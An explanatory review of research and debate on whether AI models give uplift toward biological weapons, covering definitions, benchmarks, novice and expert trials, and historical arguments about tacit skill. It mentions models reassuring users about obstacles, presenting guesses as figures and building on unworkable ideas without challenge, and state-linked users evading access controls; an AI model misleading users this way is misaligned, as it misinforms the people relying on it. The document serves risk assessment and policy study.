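# Expert disagreement about how much AI helps harmful biology, and whether policy must wait for agreement

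## What does "uplift" mean, and who is arguing about it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can explain scientific papers, plan experiments, work out why one failed and propose proteins that do not occur in nature. Biologists use them to look for drugs and vaccines. Much of the same help would be useful to someone who wanted to start an epidemic, and since 2023 researchers, companies and governments have disagreed about how much difference it makes. Some believe that AI already enables people to do dangerous work they could not otherwise do. Others think the hard parts of that work are in the laboratory, where AI's advice helps less. Governments have to decide which safeguards to require, and whether to wait for the experts to agree.

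The dispute is about *uplift*, which is how much better someone does a task with an AI tool than with the resources they would otherwise have. Those other resources, usually ordinary internet access, are called the *baseline*. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) expresses uplift as a ratio, U = HAI / H, where HAI is people's performance with the AI and H is their performance without it. A ratio of 1 means that the AI adds nothing, and a ratio of 5 means that people do five times as well with it. If nobody can do the task without the AI, H is zero and the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a reason for the closest scrutiny.

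The ratio is easy to read, but it doesn't show the starting success rate. A rise from 1 to 5 per cent gives U = 5, and so does a rise from 20 to 100 per cent, though nearly everybody still fails in the first case and nobody does in the second. If half of the people succeed without AI, U cannot exceed 2, however good the AI is.

People in the field also use the word inconsistently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes four conflicting usages. The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) looks at how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shares that focus but had given no method of measurement. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has used the word for the improvement of one model version over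 another, with no human in the comparison. Anthropic's later definition, written for cyberattacks in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), concerns how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it. Safety commitments can be vague about uplift too. One developer's framework sets its threshold for weapons of mass destruction at "material uplift" to a non-expert, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that the framework never specifies how much is material.

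### Who gets the help, from what, for which work, compared with what

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) argues that uplift becomes a clear concept only once researchers name a threat model, which describes the actor, the motive and the resources. Someone who wants to cause a public disturbance needs different things from someone who wants to harm a particular person, so studies of the two would measure success differently. A claim about uplift depends on four choices, and changing any of them can change the answer.

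How much AI helps depends partly on who is using it. A *novice*, someone with little or no laboratory training in the task, has the most to learn but may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer. For this reason, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) suggest in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that people with some university biology may benefit more than novices, while experts in the relevant field mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. A lone actor who gets information from AI still has to do the physical work, whereas an organised group can pool skills and equipment. A state programme may gain little in relative terms because its scientists are already capable, but Chan and colleagues note that a modest improvement there could matter more in absolute terms, since the state has the staff and laboratories to exploit it.

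The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence, describes a continuing debate over whether AI mainly empowers novices or makes existing experts more efficient. At least one developer, Anthropic, has shifted its concern toward more skilled users. It aimed the safeguards on its 2025 models mostly at novices trying to recreate known weapons, but it no longer gives an assurance that its models would not meaningfully help sophisticated users.

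How much AI helps depends on the tool as much as on the user. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguished between two kinds of tool, and much later work has kept the distinction. A *large language model* (LLM) is a general AI system that answers questions and carries out tasks in text, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. It can combine scattered sources, adapt an explanation to a beginner and point out a problem that the user did not know to ask about, so its main effect would be to give more people access to capabilities that already exist. A *biological design tool* is an AI model trained on biological data to predict or design molecules or genomes. Skilled users might eventually use such tools to make something worse than nature produces, which would increase the maximum possible harm without necessarily increasing the number of people who could cause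 it. Participants at a 2025 expert meeting, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises, discussed these two dangers as diffusion and amplification. The dangers call for different safeguards because a chatbot's refusals do nothing to restrict a design tool that anyone can download, and most biological AI tools can be downloaded by anyone.

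Agents have since made the distinction less clear. An *agent* is an AI system, usually built on an LLM, that plans a task in several steps and operates other software to complete it. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes agents that choose a suitable biological tool, prepare its inputs and interpret its results. With such an agent, a user needs less expertise to use tools built for specialists, and an expert may be able to attempt more ambitious designs.

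Broadly, turning an idea into harm requires knowledge, materials, laboratory work and release. An AI system that contributes a great deal of knowledge may contribute little to the rest. Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory reserve the term "real uplift" for a gain in what an untrained person can competently do in a *wet lab*, where biologists do physical work rather than work at a computer. Someone who writes a better plan with AI has shown a gain in knowledge but may still fail at the laboratory work.

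Much of the gap consists of *tacit knowledge*, skill that people learn by practice and that written instructions don't fully convey. A bread recipe, for example, gives the quantities and times but not the feel of the dough. Sandbrink divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to how well AI might supply each. "Somatic" tacit knowledge is physical skill, such as the muscle memory of handling a pipette, and an AI assistant may do little to supply it. "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments to a method that an expert could explain but nobody has properly documented. "Communal" tacit knowledge is spread across specialists in different fields. An LLM seems more able to supply the weak and communal kinds, because it draws on text from many disciplines and can respond to a description of a particular failure. Laboratory robots might eventually reduce the need for somatic skill.

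Sandbrink uses the historical case of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons although its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology. He thinks tailored advice might have helped the cult overcome some of its mistakes, but concedes that it had other reasons to fail. The case shows that a trained scientist with written methods can still lack something essential, but it doesn't show how much of it an AI system could have provided.

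Materials are a separate obstacle. Laboratories routinely order *synthetic DNA*, which a company or a machine builds to match a sequence the customer supplies as text. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that an AI-generated design is only a digital prediction and harms nobody until someone produces it. Synthesis turns the sequence into a physical molecule. *Synthesis screening* means checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customers placing them, before shipping. It therefore applies to many routes to harm, whether or not AI had a part in the design.

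The remaining choice, the baseline, can reverse a conclusion. CSET stresses that even non-experts could cause biological harm before AI tools arrived, and the more a person can do without AI, the less AI can add. Internet access is also a less stable baseline than it was, because people in a study's comparison group may consult an AI model without permission. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists this problem among the threats to such experiments. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead uses *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, as its baseline. Compared with them, it judges the contribution of a new model, Beam, to biological weapons capability to be "immaterial". That can be true even if the help available to an ordinary person has grown a great deal compared with a search engine alone. If every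 developer compares its new model with the best open-weight one, each increase can look small even when the total increase is large.

### Three claims that need different evidence

In public debate about uplift, people often conflate the claims that AI helps now, that it will help soon, and that the help makes catastrophe much more likely.

An experiment can test whether AI helps now, at least for the people, task and model involved. But AI changes, and the results can be out of date by the time they influence policy. One participant at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting said that research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and used AI models from 2022.

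Whether AI will soon help with harmful biology is a forecast that no trial of present models can settle. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that within two to three years AI could "greatly widen the range of actors" who can mount a sophisticated biological attack. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* says that, without sufficient guardrails, designing pathogens more dangerous than natural ones could become feasible "within the next few years", though it adds that the timeline is uncertain. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) treats the forecast as reason enough to act and wants layered defences in place before the capabilities become undeniable.

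The claim about catastrophe also depends on how many people would try to cause one, which obstacles would still stop them, and how far the harm would spread. Someone can consistently accept that LLMs help novices today but doubt that they make disaster much more likely, because few people want to cause one or because the remaining obstacles are high. Others may think that LLMs help only slightly today and still consider the danger grave, because they expect rapid progress or worry about giving a small gain to very many users.

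A figure from September 2026 shows how easily the claims merge. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reported that 70 per cent of them believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. The figure as reported combines people who see the danger today with people who expect it in 2029. It also does not measure how large an increase either group had in mind.

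### The parties

AI developers build the models, run many of the tests and set the thresholds at which they promise stronger safeguards. They also see misuse that outsiders cannot. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that the companies measure uplift by incompatible methods, so nobody can compare their results. Biosecurity researchers have mostly pressed for earlier action, but they overlap with industry. The signatories of the NTI statement include academic biologists and public health specialists as well as employees of Anthropic and of Twist Bioscience, which makes synthetic DNA.

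Sceptics of the evidence have different doubts. Some argue that equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures are still obstacles for novices. CSET worries that attention to AI alone may draw effort away from older gaps in biosecurity. Turner, who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, examines in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) how far what evaluations measure is from an estimate of real-world risk. These arguments do not show that the danger is small, and the Federation of American Scientists cautions against assuming either that impressive outputs mean real capability or that today's bottlenecks will last.

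Scholars of weapons programmes draw on a longer historical record. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* is a standard reference on the role of expertise and organisation, and Sandbrink draws on it to argue that the Soviet and Iraqi programmes struggled to coordinate large teams in secret. Others study motive. Nathan Paxton argues in NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* that a state's decision to seek such weapons depends on its strategic aims and its perception of rivals, so talk of AI superiority could itself raise the danger, apart from anything the models can do.

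Forecasters try to quantify the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gathered predictions from 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters about the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Governments commission tests, write the rules, and hold classified information about weapons programmes that the other parties cannot check.

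### From the first warnings to late 2026

A classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology drew attention to the issue in the first half of 2023. Students without scientific training questioned chatbots about pandemic pathogens. In June, Sandbrink published a paper distinguishing LLMs from biological design tools. Later that year, a White House executive order called for evaluations of whether AI lowers the barriers to biological and other weapons. RAND and OpenAI published early comparisons of AI with internet access in 2024. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) judged that AI was lowering some barriers for both novices and experts, but that its real-world effect remained unclear. During 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

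Researchers then moved to the wet lab, with the Los Alamos pilot in December 2025 and, in February 2026, a larger randomised controlled trial, which assigns people to the AI or the comparison group by chance. In June 2026 an open letter called for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. The next month the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, in *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026), added AI to its list of priority biodefence technologies. In August a Stanford team reported a synthetic virus it had designed with generative AI. In September Anthropic described five cases in which people had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development, to its knowledge the first such disclosure by any private company. Google reported a case of its own the same month. In a passage that Bettelheim and Owens quote, Anthropic took its cases as evidence of state-linked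 research efforts that routinely evade its access controls, "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". Anthropic did not assert that the scientists involved intended harm.

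## What have experiments on AI help with biology found?

Most experiments on uplift have been done at a computer, because written tests are cheap and safe. AI does very well on these tests, and novices who use it do much better than novices who don't. The few wet-lab experiments have found smaller and less certain gains.

### How models score against experts

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers can use to score any model. Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025 to measure practical help with virology, such as working out why an experiment failed. Test takers must pick every true statement from a list of four to ten. Such a list allows 16 to 1,024 combinations, so guessing rarely works.

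To set the expert baseline, virologists answered questions in their own specialties that they had not seen before. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, could use anything except LLMs and colleagues, and averaged about 22 per cent. The questions are hard and the marking is strict, so the low score does not mean that virologists fail at most of their laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of the virologists in early 2025. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that it remained unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work that they could not otherwise do.

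Newer models score more than twice the expert average. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 57 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview in its system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and risks. The September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives 58 per cent. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54 per cent for OpenAI's mid-2026 model when it works without OpenAI's agent software. Differences of a few points mean little. When Anthropic updated how it runs the test, Claude Opus 5 fell from 59 to 55 per cent and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 56 to 59, which reversed their order.

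SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has three other benchmarks of biological knowledge, and GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every human expert on all four. Once a model has outscored every expert, a higher score is weak evidence of what else it could help someone do.

Some benchmarks require an agent to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. *ABC-Bench* (2026) combines biology with programming, and leading models match or exceed human experts on it. In a separate demonstration, an OpenAI model wrote and ran a procedure that assembled DNA on a laboratory robot. This was physical lab work, but the robot provided the manual skill.

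Agents do worse when they must decide what to do next from a laboratory's own records. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) built the 20 tasks in *LabBench* from real decisions in drug discovery and genomics. They gave each agent the evidence the scientists had at the time, but not the scientists' decision, and graded the agent's choice of next step. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The scores are rough because there were only 20 tasks, with one attempt at each. The 95 per cent interval for GPT-6 Astra is 34 to 48 per cent.

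OpenAI has raised a related doubt about older benchmarks, many of which use charts and images that scientists selected for publication, whereas everyday lab work produces failed experiments and ambiguous images. In November 2026, its *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data.

### What novices can do with an LLM at a computer

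A model's high score does not show how much the model would help a person. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured that help directly on eight benchmarks. Ten people without a science background answered written questions over two months, alternating between using LLMs and using only the internet. Another 47 people with science backgrounds and programming skills did longer coding and agent-based tasks, usually one each, with or without LLMs. Participants with LLMs could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The time limit for the longest tasks was 13 hours.

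Accuracy was about 5 per cent for novices without LLMs and just over 17 per cent for novices with them. Novices with LLMs were therefore right about 3.4 times as often, which corresponds to the ratio U that Vaccaro and colleagues use for uplift. This is a large gain, although novices with LLMs still got more than four-fifths of the answers wrong. The headline figure, that they were 4.16 times as accurate, is an *odds ratio*, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. An odds ratio compares the odds of success in two groups, where the odds are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing.

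On the VCT, novices scored 5.1 per cent with the internet alone and 27.7 per cent with LLMs, above the expert average. Novices with LLMs also beat the experts on two of the other three benchmarks that had expert scores. On the third, a test of molecular biology, the experts scored 32.5 per cent and the novices 25.3 per cent. The comparison is not quite fair to the experts, who had at most half an hour per question, while Zhang and colleagues gave novices ample time. Some of the novices also had experience in testing language models or writing prompts for them, so they may have used the models better than most people would.

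LLMs gave no advantage on one of the eight benchmarks, a long virology problem on which people scored 58.2 per cent without them and 53.4 per cent with them. The researchers had given every participant the paper the problem was based on. They suspect that this removed most of the work an LLM could have saved, since participants no longer had to find the right source. The evidence for that explanation is weak, because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

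The LLMs often did better alone than with a novice. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2 per cent, almost twice the score of novices with LLMs. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, which suggests that some were rejecting correct answers. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, novices with LLMs scored 27.8 per cent and the best model alone scored 21.1 per cent.

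Participants were also overconfident. When they said they were 100 per cent confident, novices with LLMs were right about 45 per cent of the time, and novices without LLMs about 35 per cent. In a laboratory, a confident mistake can waste a week of work.

### Plans that nobody carried out

In other trials, people write a plan for an attack and experts grade it. RAND's 2024 study compared 15 teams, some of which had access to LLMs from the summer of 2023, and found no significant difference in how viable their plans were. OpenAI's 2024 study gave GPT-4 to half of its 100 participants, who were 50 experts and 50 students, and found small gains in accuracy that could be due to chance.

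*Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, describes a 2025 Anthropic trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Zhang and colleagues describe the gain with Claude as notable. The gain was one reason Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4, a step it called precautionary. The Future of Life Institute credited none of the six other developers on its list with such a trial.

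*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger study, done for Amazon. The researchers recruited 527 people with limited relevant education to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and roughly 140 of them worked on biology. One group had an unreleased model from the start, another never had it, and a third wrote a plan without it on the first day and revised the plan with it on the second. The experts who graded the plans did not know which ones involved the model.

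The researchers found no material uplift in biology, but their definition of "material" was demanding. An improvement had to be statistically significant, cover at least 10 per cent of the grading scale, and appear both when people wrote new plans and when they revised old ones. The improvement in radiological plans met this standard. In biology, the experts judged that the model had given expert-quality instruction for 19 per cent of the plans that involved it. Such a strict rule prevents false alarms, but it can miss a real improvement that appears only in new plans or only in revised ones.

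In a November 2026 trial, the developer Reflection asked novices to write a laboratory plan with either its own model, Beam, or Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices, but acknowledges a small sample and a significant outlier. A sample that small could easily miss a real gain, so Reflection's failure to detect uplift doesn't show that there is none.

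### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest wet-lab trial of uplift so far. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices came to a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Most were undergraduates and half had a background in biological subjects, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

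An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The LLM group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without *safety classifiers*, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests. The researchers blocked LLMs on the internet-only group's devices and network. Before the assignment, everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using LLMs, but nobody taught them the biology.

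The participants worked on five tasks: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Together these tasks model *viral reverse genetics* (making a virus from its known genetic sequence). None of them used a dangerous pathogen. The instructions gave each goal but not a method, and participants chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could make as many attempts as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

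Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure as completion of the three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production). Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The *risk ratio*, which is the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79. "Risk" here means the chance of success. The LLM group did slightly worse, but so few people finished that one more success with LLMs and one fewer without would have raised the ratio to 1.23.

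The LLM group had a higher success rate on all five individual tasks except molecular cloning. None of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. The difference in cell culture came closest to significance, with 68.8 per cent succeeding with LLMs and 55.3 per cent without. The LLM group also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference in cell culture success was larger (79.7 per cent against 62.5 per cent) and statistically significant. That comparison is less reliable, because the people who stayed with the trial in one group may differ from those who stayed in the other.

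Counting only finished tasks also hides partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks, leaving out micropipetting, into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of the LLM group than of the control group reached the step. (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the organisation that ran the trial, counts the steps differently and gives 16 of 17.) These are not 21 independent results, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. In a statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps, the probability that LLMs helped people get further was between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task.

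### What "no significant difference" leaves open

The researchers calculated that, if LLMs made no difference, chance would produce a main result at least this favourable to LLMs about 76 per cent of the time. The trial therefore gives no reason to reject the idea that LLMs made no difference to completing the core tasks, but it does not show that they made none.

The 95 per cent *confidence interval* for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval the same way each time, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true ratio. The data are therefore reasonably compatible with LLMs cutting the completion rate to about a quarter of what it would have been, having no effect on it, or more than doubling it.

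The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the LLM group to complete the core tasks, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed also overestimated completion. A trial's *power* is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if that effect is real. With so few completions, this trial had 36 per cent power to detect a doubling of the odds and 73 per cent power to detect a tripling. A tripling of the odds would raise completion from the internet group's 6.6 per cent to about 17 per cent, and more than a quarter of trials like this one would fail to detect an increase that large.

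To get a more precise estimate, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. The model uses the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others, and accounts for differences in participants' skill. It estimates that LLMs multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent *credible interval* from 0.74 to 2.62. This means that, if the model's assumptions are right, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true value is in that range. The upper limit matches that of the main result only by coincidence. The model gives an 85.5 per cent probability that LLMs help at all.

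This estimate deserves some caution because Hong and colleagues chose the analysis after the trial, though the other models they tried gave broadly similar pooled results. A gain of about 40 per cent on a typical task fits the data best, but the data are also consistent with no gain or a doubling. The pooled estimate makes a fivefold or tenfold gain very unlikely for these novices and these LLMs.

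The intervals also don't account for work that the trial left out. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they never combined the tasks into one continuous project. The researchers simplified some tasks, especially molecular cloning. They warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, since more skilled users with better tools might get more from the same models.

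### Ten employees at Los Alamos

The earlier experiment by Romero-Severson and colleagues was much smaller. Ten employees with no wet-lab experience spent about three days trying to get bacteria to produce a particular protein. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, three of the five with o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five without it.

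The success rate was three times as high with o1 (three out of five people, against one out of five without it), but chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in the same direction about a quarter of the time. The results after a second attempt are also unclear. One more person succeeded in each group, which should bring the totals to four with o1 and two without, but the paper reports three without.

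Experts also stepped in when participants in either group got stuck, so the success rates do not show what novices could do without expert help. The researchers call the experiment a pilot and acknowledge that it is too small to support a statistical conclusion. They doubt that such studies should aim for statistical significance, because people vary so much in aptitude and temperament. They would rather observe closely where people fail and how the AI helps or misleads them.

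In an early version of the study, volunteers used a ChatGPT model that could take in video and audio. It repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The o1 model did not seem to have this problem, but participants complained that its answers were so detailed that reading them slowed their work.

### Trained biologists

People with doctorates might also misuse AI, and Anthropic has tested how much it helps them. For the Claude Mythos Preview system card, it asked biologists without a background in weapons or defence to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Six had only the internet, ten had Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had a version of Mythos Preview trained without its usual refusals. Each had 16 hours.

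Graders checked the protocols for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Protocols from the Mythos Preview group had 4.3 critical failures on average, against 6.6 with Opus 4.6, and were significantly better than those from the internet group. But nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best one had two critical failures. Counting failures shows a clear improvement that counting working protocols would miss, because every group would score zero. Anthropic adds that there is a large gap between having even a perfect protocol and carrying it out.

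Comparisons across models are less reliable. In an earlier trial, protocols written with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than those written with the newer Opus 4.6. That may be due to the small groups or to different conditions, since the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days and the later groups had three. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols as an agent, without a biologist. These averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as the protocols from biologists using the model. As in the study by Zhang and colleagues, it is unclear what the people added.

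Another ten biologists used Mythos Preview to develop plans for a catastrophic biological event. The graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and much better because of the model. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on participants' unworkable ideas without questioning them.

The September card describes a more encouraging exercise, with a defensive aim. Anthropic formed five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled in using LLMs, to devise a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart, and the best generalist team beat a specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants believed they could not have completed the task without the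 model. Every team used the model, so the exercise cannot show how much it improved their performance. The results do suggest that biologists can do well outside their specialty when working with someone who knows how to use the model.

### Why the gains shrink at the bench

The table compares the main trials in which groups received different kinds of help. The figures measure different things, so a larger number in one row does not mean a larger uplift.

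| Study | Participants | AI | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Several models, mostly from 2025 | Correct answers on computer tasks | About 5% without LLMs, over 17% with |
| Gupta and colleagues | About 140 novices in biology | One unreleased model | Expert grades for written plans | No material uplift in biology |
| Anthropic | 28 biologists with doctorates | Claude Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview | Critical failures in a written protocol | 6.6 with Opus 4.6, 4.3 with Mythos Preview |
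| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | OpenAI's o1 | Success in a wet-lab task at the first attempt | 1 of 5 without AI, 3 of 5 with |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Several models from mid-2025 | Completion of three core wet-lab tasks | 6.6% without LLMs, 5.2% with |

The contrast between Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues is the most informative, because the novices in both studies used models of about the same age and started from similarly low success rates. If LLMs had raised the odds of success in the laboratory as much as they did at the computer, about 17 people in Hong's LLM group would have completed the core tasks instead of four. The 3.4-fold gain at the computer is above the upper limit of 2.62 for the laboratory result, so small numbers probably do not explain the whole gap. They might explain part of it, because the lower end of Zhang's interval is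 a gain of about 2.4-fold, which is compatible with Hong's result.

The scoring is part of the explanation. Each question on a computer test counts separately, and a novice can get it right by copying an LLM's answer without understanding it. In a laboratory, the novice has to act on the answer, notice whether it worked and carry on to the next step. Success on the core tasks required three difficult pieces of work, so someone could get help from an LLM on two of them and still be counted as a failure.

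How people ask their questions also matters. Experts write the questions for tests like the VCT and include the relevant facts in the right technical terms. A novice at a bench has to notice that something is wrong and work out what to ask. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 40 per cent of the LLM group never uploaded a picture, although the models could interpret images. But participants who exchanged more text with the models were no more likely to succeed at cell culture.

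There is some evidence that the remaining difficulty came from a lack of physical skill, but this does not fully explain the differences between tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM, perhaps because a video can show what a technique looks like. Cell culture depends on clean technique and a trained eye, and the researchers had expected novices to find it difficult. However, more than half of the internet group managed it, and LLMs seemed to help more with it than with any other task. Molecular cloning required participants to analyse sequences and choose the right materials, which LLMs might be expected to do well, but it was the only task on which the LLM group had a lower success rate than the internet group.

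Hong and colleagues found from the participants' conversations that the models frequently produced incorrect sequences for cloning and recommended the wrong materials. The LLM group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but was about equally likely to request the right ones. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the same conversations for SecureBio and RAND. They also found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

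An expert might have noticed such mistakes. In tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them into their plans. Some of the model's figures turned out to be guesses, and it reassured users about practical obstacles until someone questioned it.

The age of the models cannot explain the difference between the studies by Zhang and Hong, but it limits how far either study's results apply to late 2026. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models' advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. The older models had recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method for joining them, while a 2026 model got both right. Chan and colleagues note that a model can also be more capable when working as an agent than when only answering questions. A new trial might therefore find a larger effect,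 though better advice would not show how many novices could carry it out.

No published wet-lab trial of uplift appears to have used 2026 models, and none appears to have compared experienced biologists with and without AI. Reflection says its wet-lab trials are at an early stage, and Anthropic is supporting longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skill. The best laboratory evidence so far is about novices who used models that are now more than a year old.

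## Why do experts who have read the same results still disagree?

Much of the disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted every trial result. In *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong used LLMs to break arguments about AI risk from a popular interview podcast into five kinds of premise: definitions, current facts, forecasts, beliefs about causes, and values. In the debate about whether AI threatens human survival, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and beliefs about causes, and rarely disagreed about current facts.

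The dispute over uplift looks similar, although the study was not about biology and podcast guests are not a sample of biosecurity experts. Two people can agree that about 5 per cent of novices with LLMs finished the core tasks in the trial by Hong and colleagues, and still disagree about what stopped the rest, whether novices are the people to worry about, or what a newer model would change.

### Novices or trained scientists

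Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries about how many people might misuse AI. In an essay quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, he writes that powerful AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". If such people are the main danger, the novice trials studied the right group, and the weak laboratory result is some reassurance about the models of mid-2025. But most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worry more about sophisticated actors, since a disgruntled virologist with AI is more likely to succeed than an untrained person with the same AI.

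On that view, novice trials measure the wrong group. Someone with training can ask a precise question, recognise a bad answer and put a good one into practice, so they should benefit from a better model before a novice does. By the time novices succeed in a trial, similar models may have been helping partly trained people for some time, and a government that waits for the novice result will get its warning late. Two past cases give this argument some support. People with graduate training led Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme, and US investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a government biodefence researcher.

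The best argument for worrying more about novices than virologists is that novices greatly outnumber them, so even a small chance of success for each novice could matter more in total. Trained people can also do more without AI, which leaves less for AI to add. Wet-lab trials with experienced biologists would show how much AI helps them, but not how many would ever want to cause harm.

### Can AI replace skill learned at the bench?

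The strongest case for doubting that AI helps much comes from the history of biological weapons programmes. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and a colleague interviewed scientists, technicians and managers who had worked in the US and Soviet programmes. She concluded that the main barrier was the need for expertise, much of it tacit, and that neither equipment nor written information could replace it.

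*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* applies this conclusion to AI. Its main example is an anthrax weapon that a Russian institute designed and a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, had to produce. The plant received extensive written protocols and samples, but production still took five years. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them. They then needed three more years to adapt the process to the new site's equipment, conditions and expertise.

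She gives further examples in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. One Soviet institute recruited leading civilian virologists, who took about five years to learn weapons work even though experienced weapons scientists trained them. Veterans of the American programme, which started with no such expertise, told her that it needed about two decades. Skill with one organism also helped little with another. A former Soviet scientist first told her that terrorists could easily make an anthrax weapon, but he changed his mind after describing each stage at her request.

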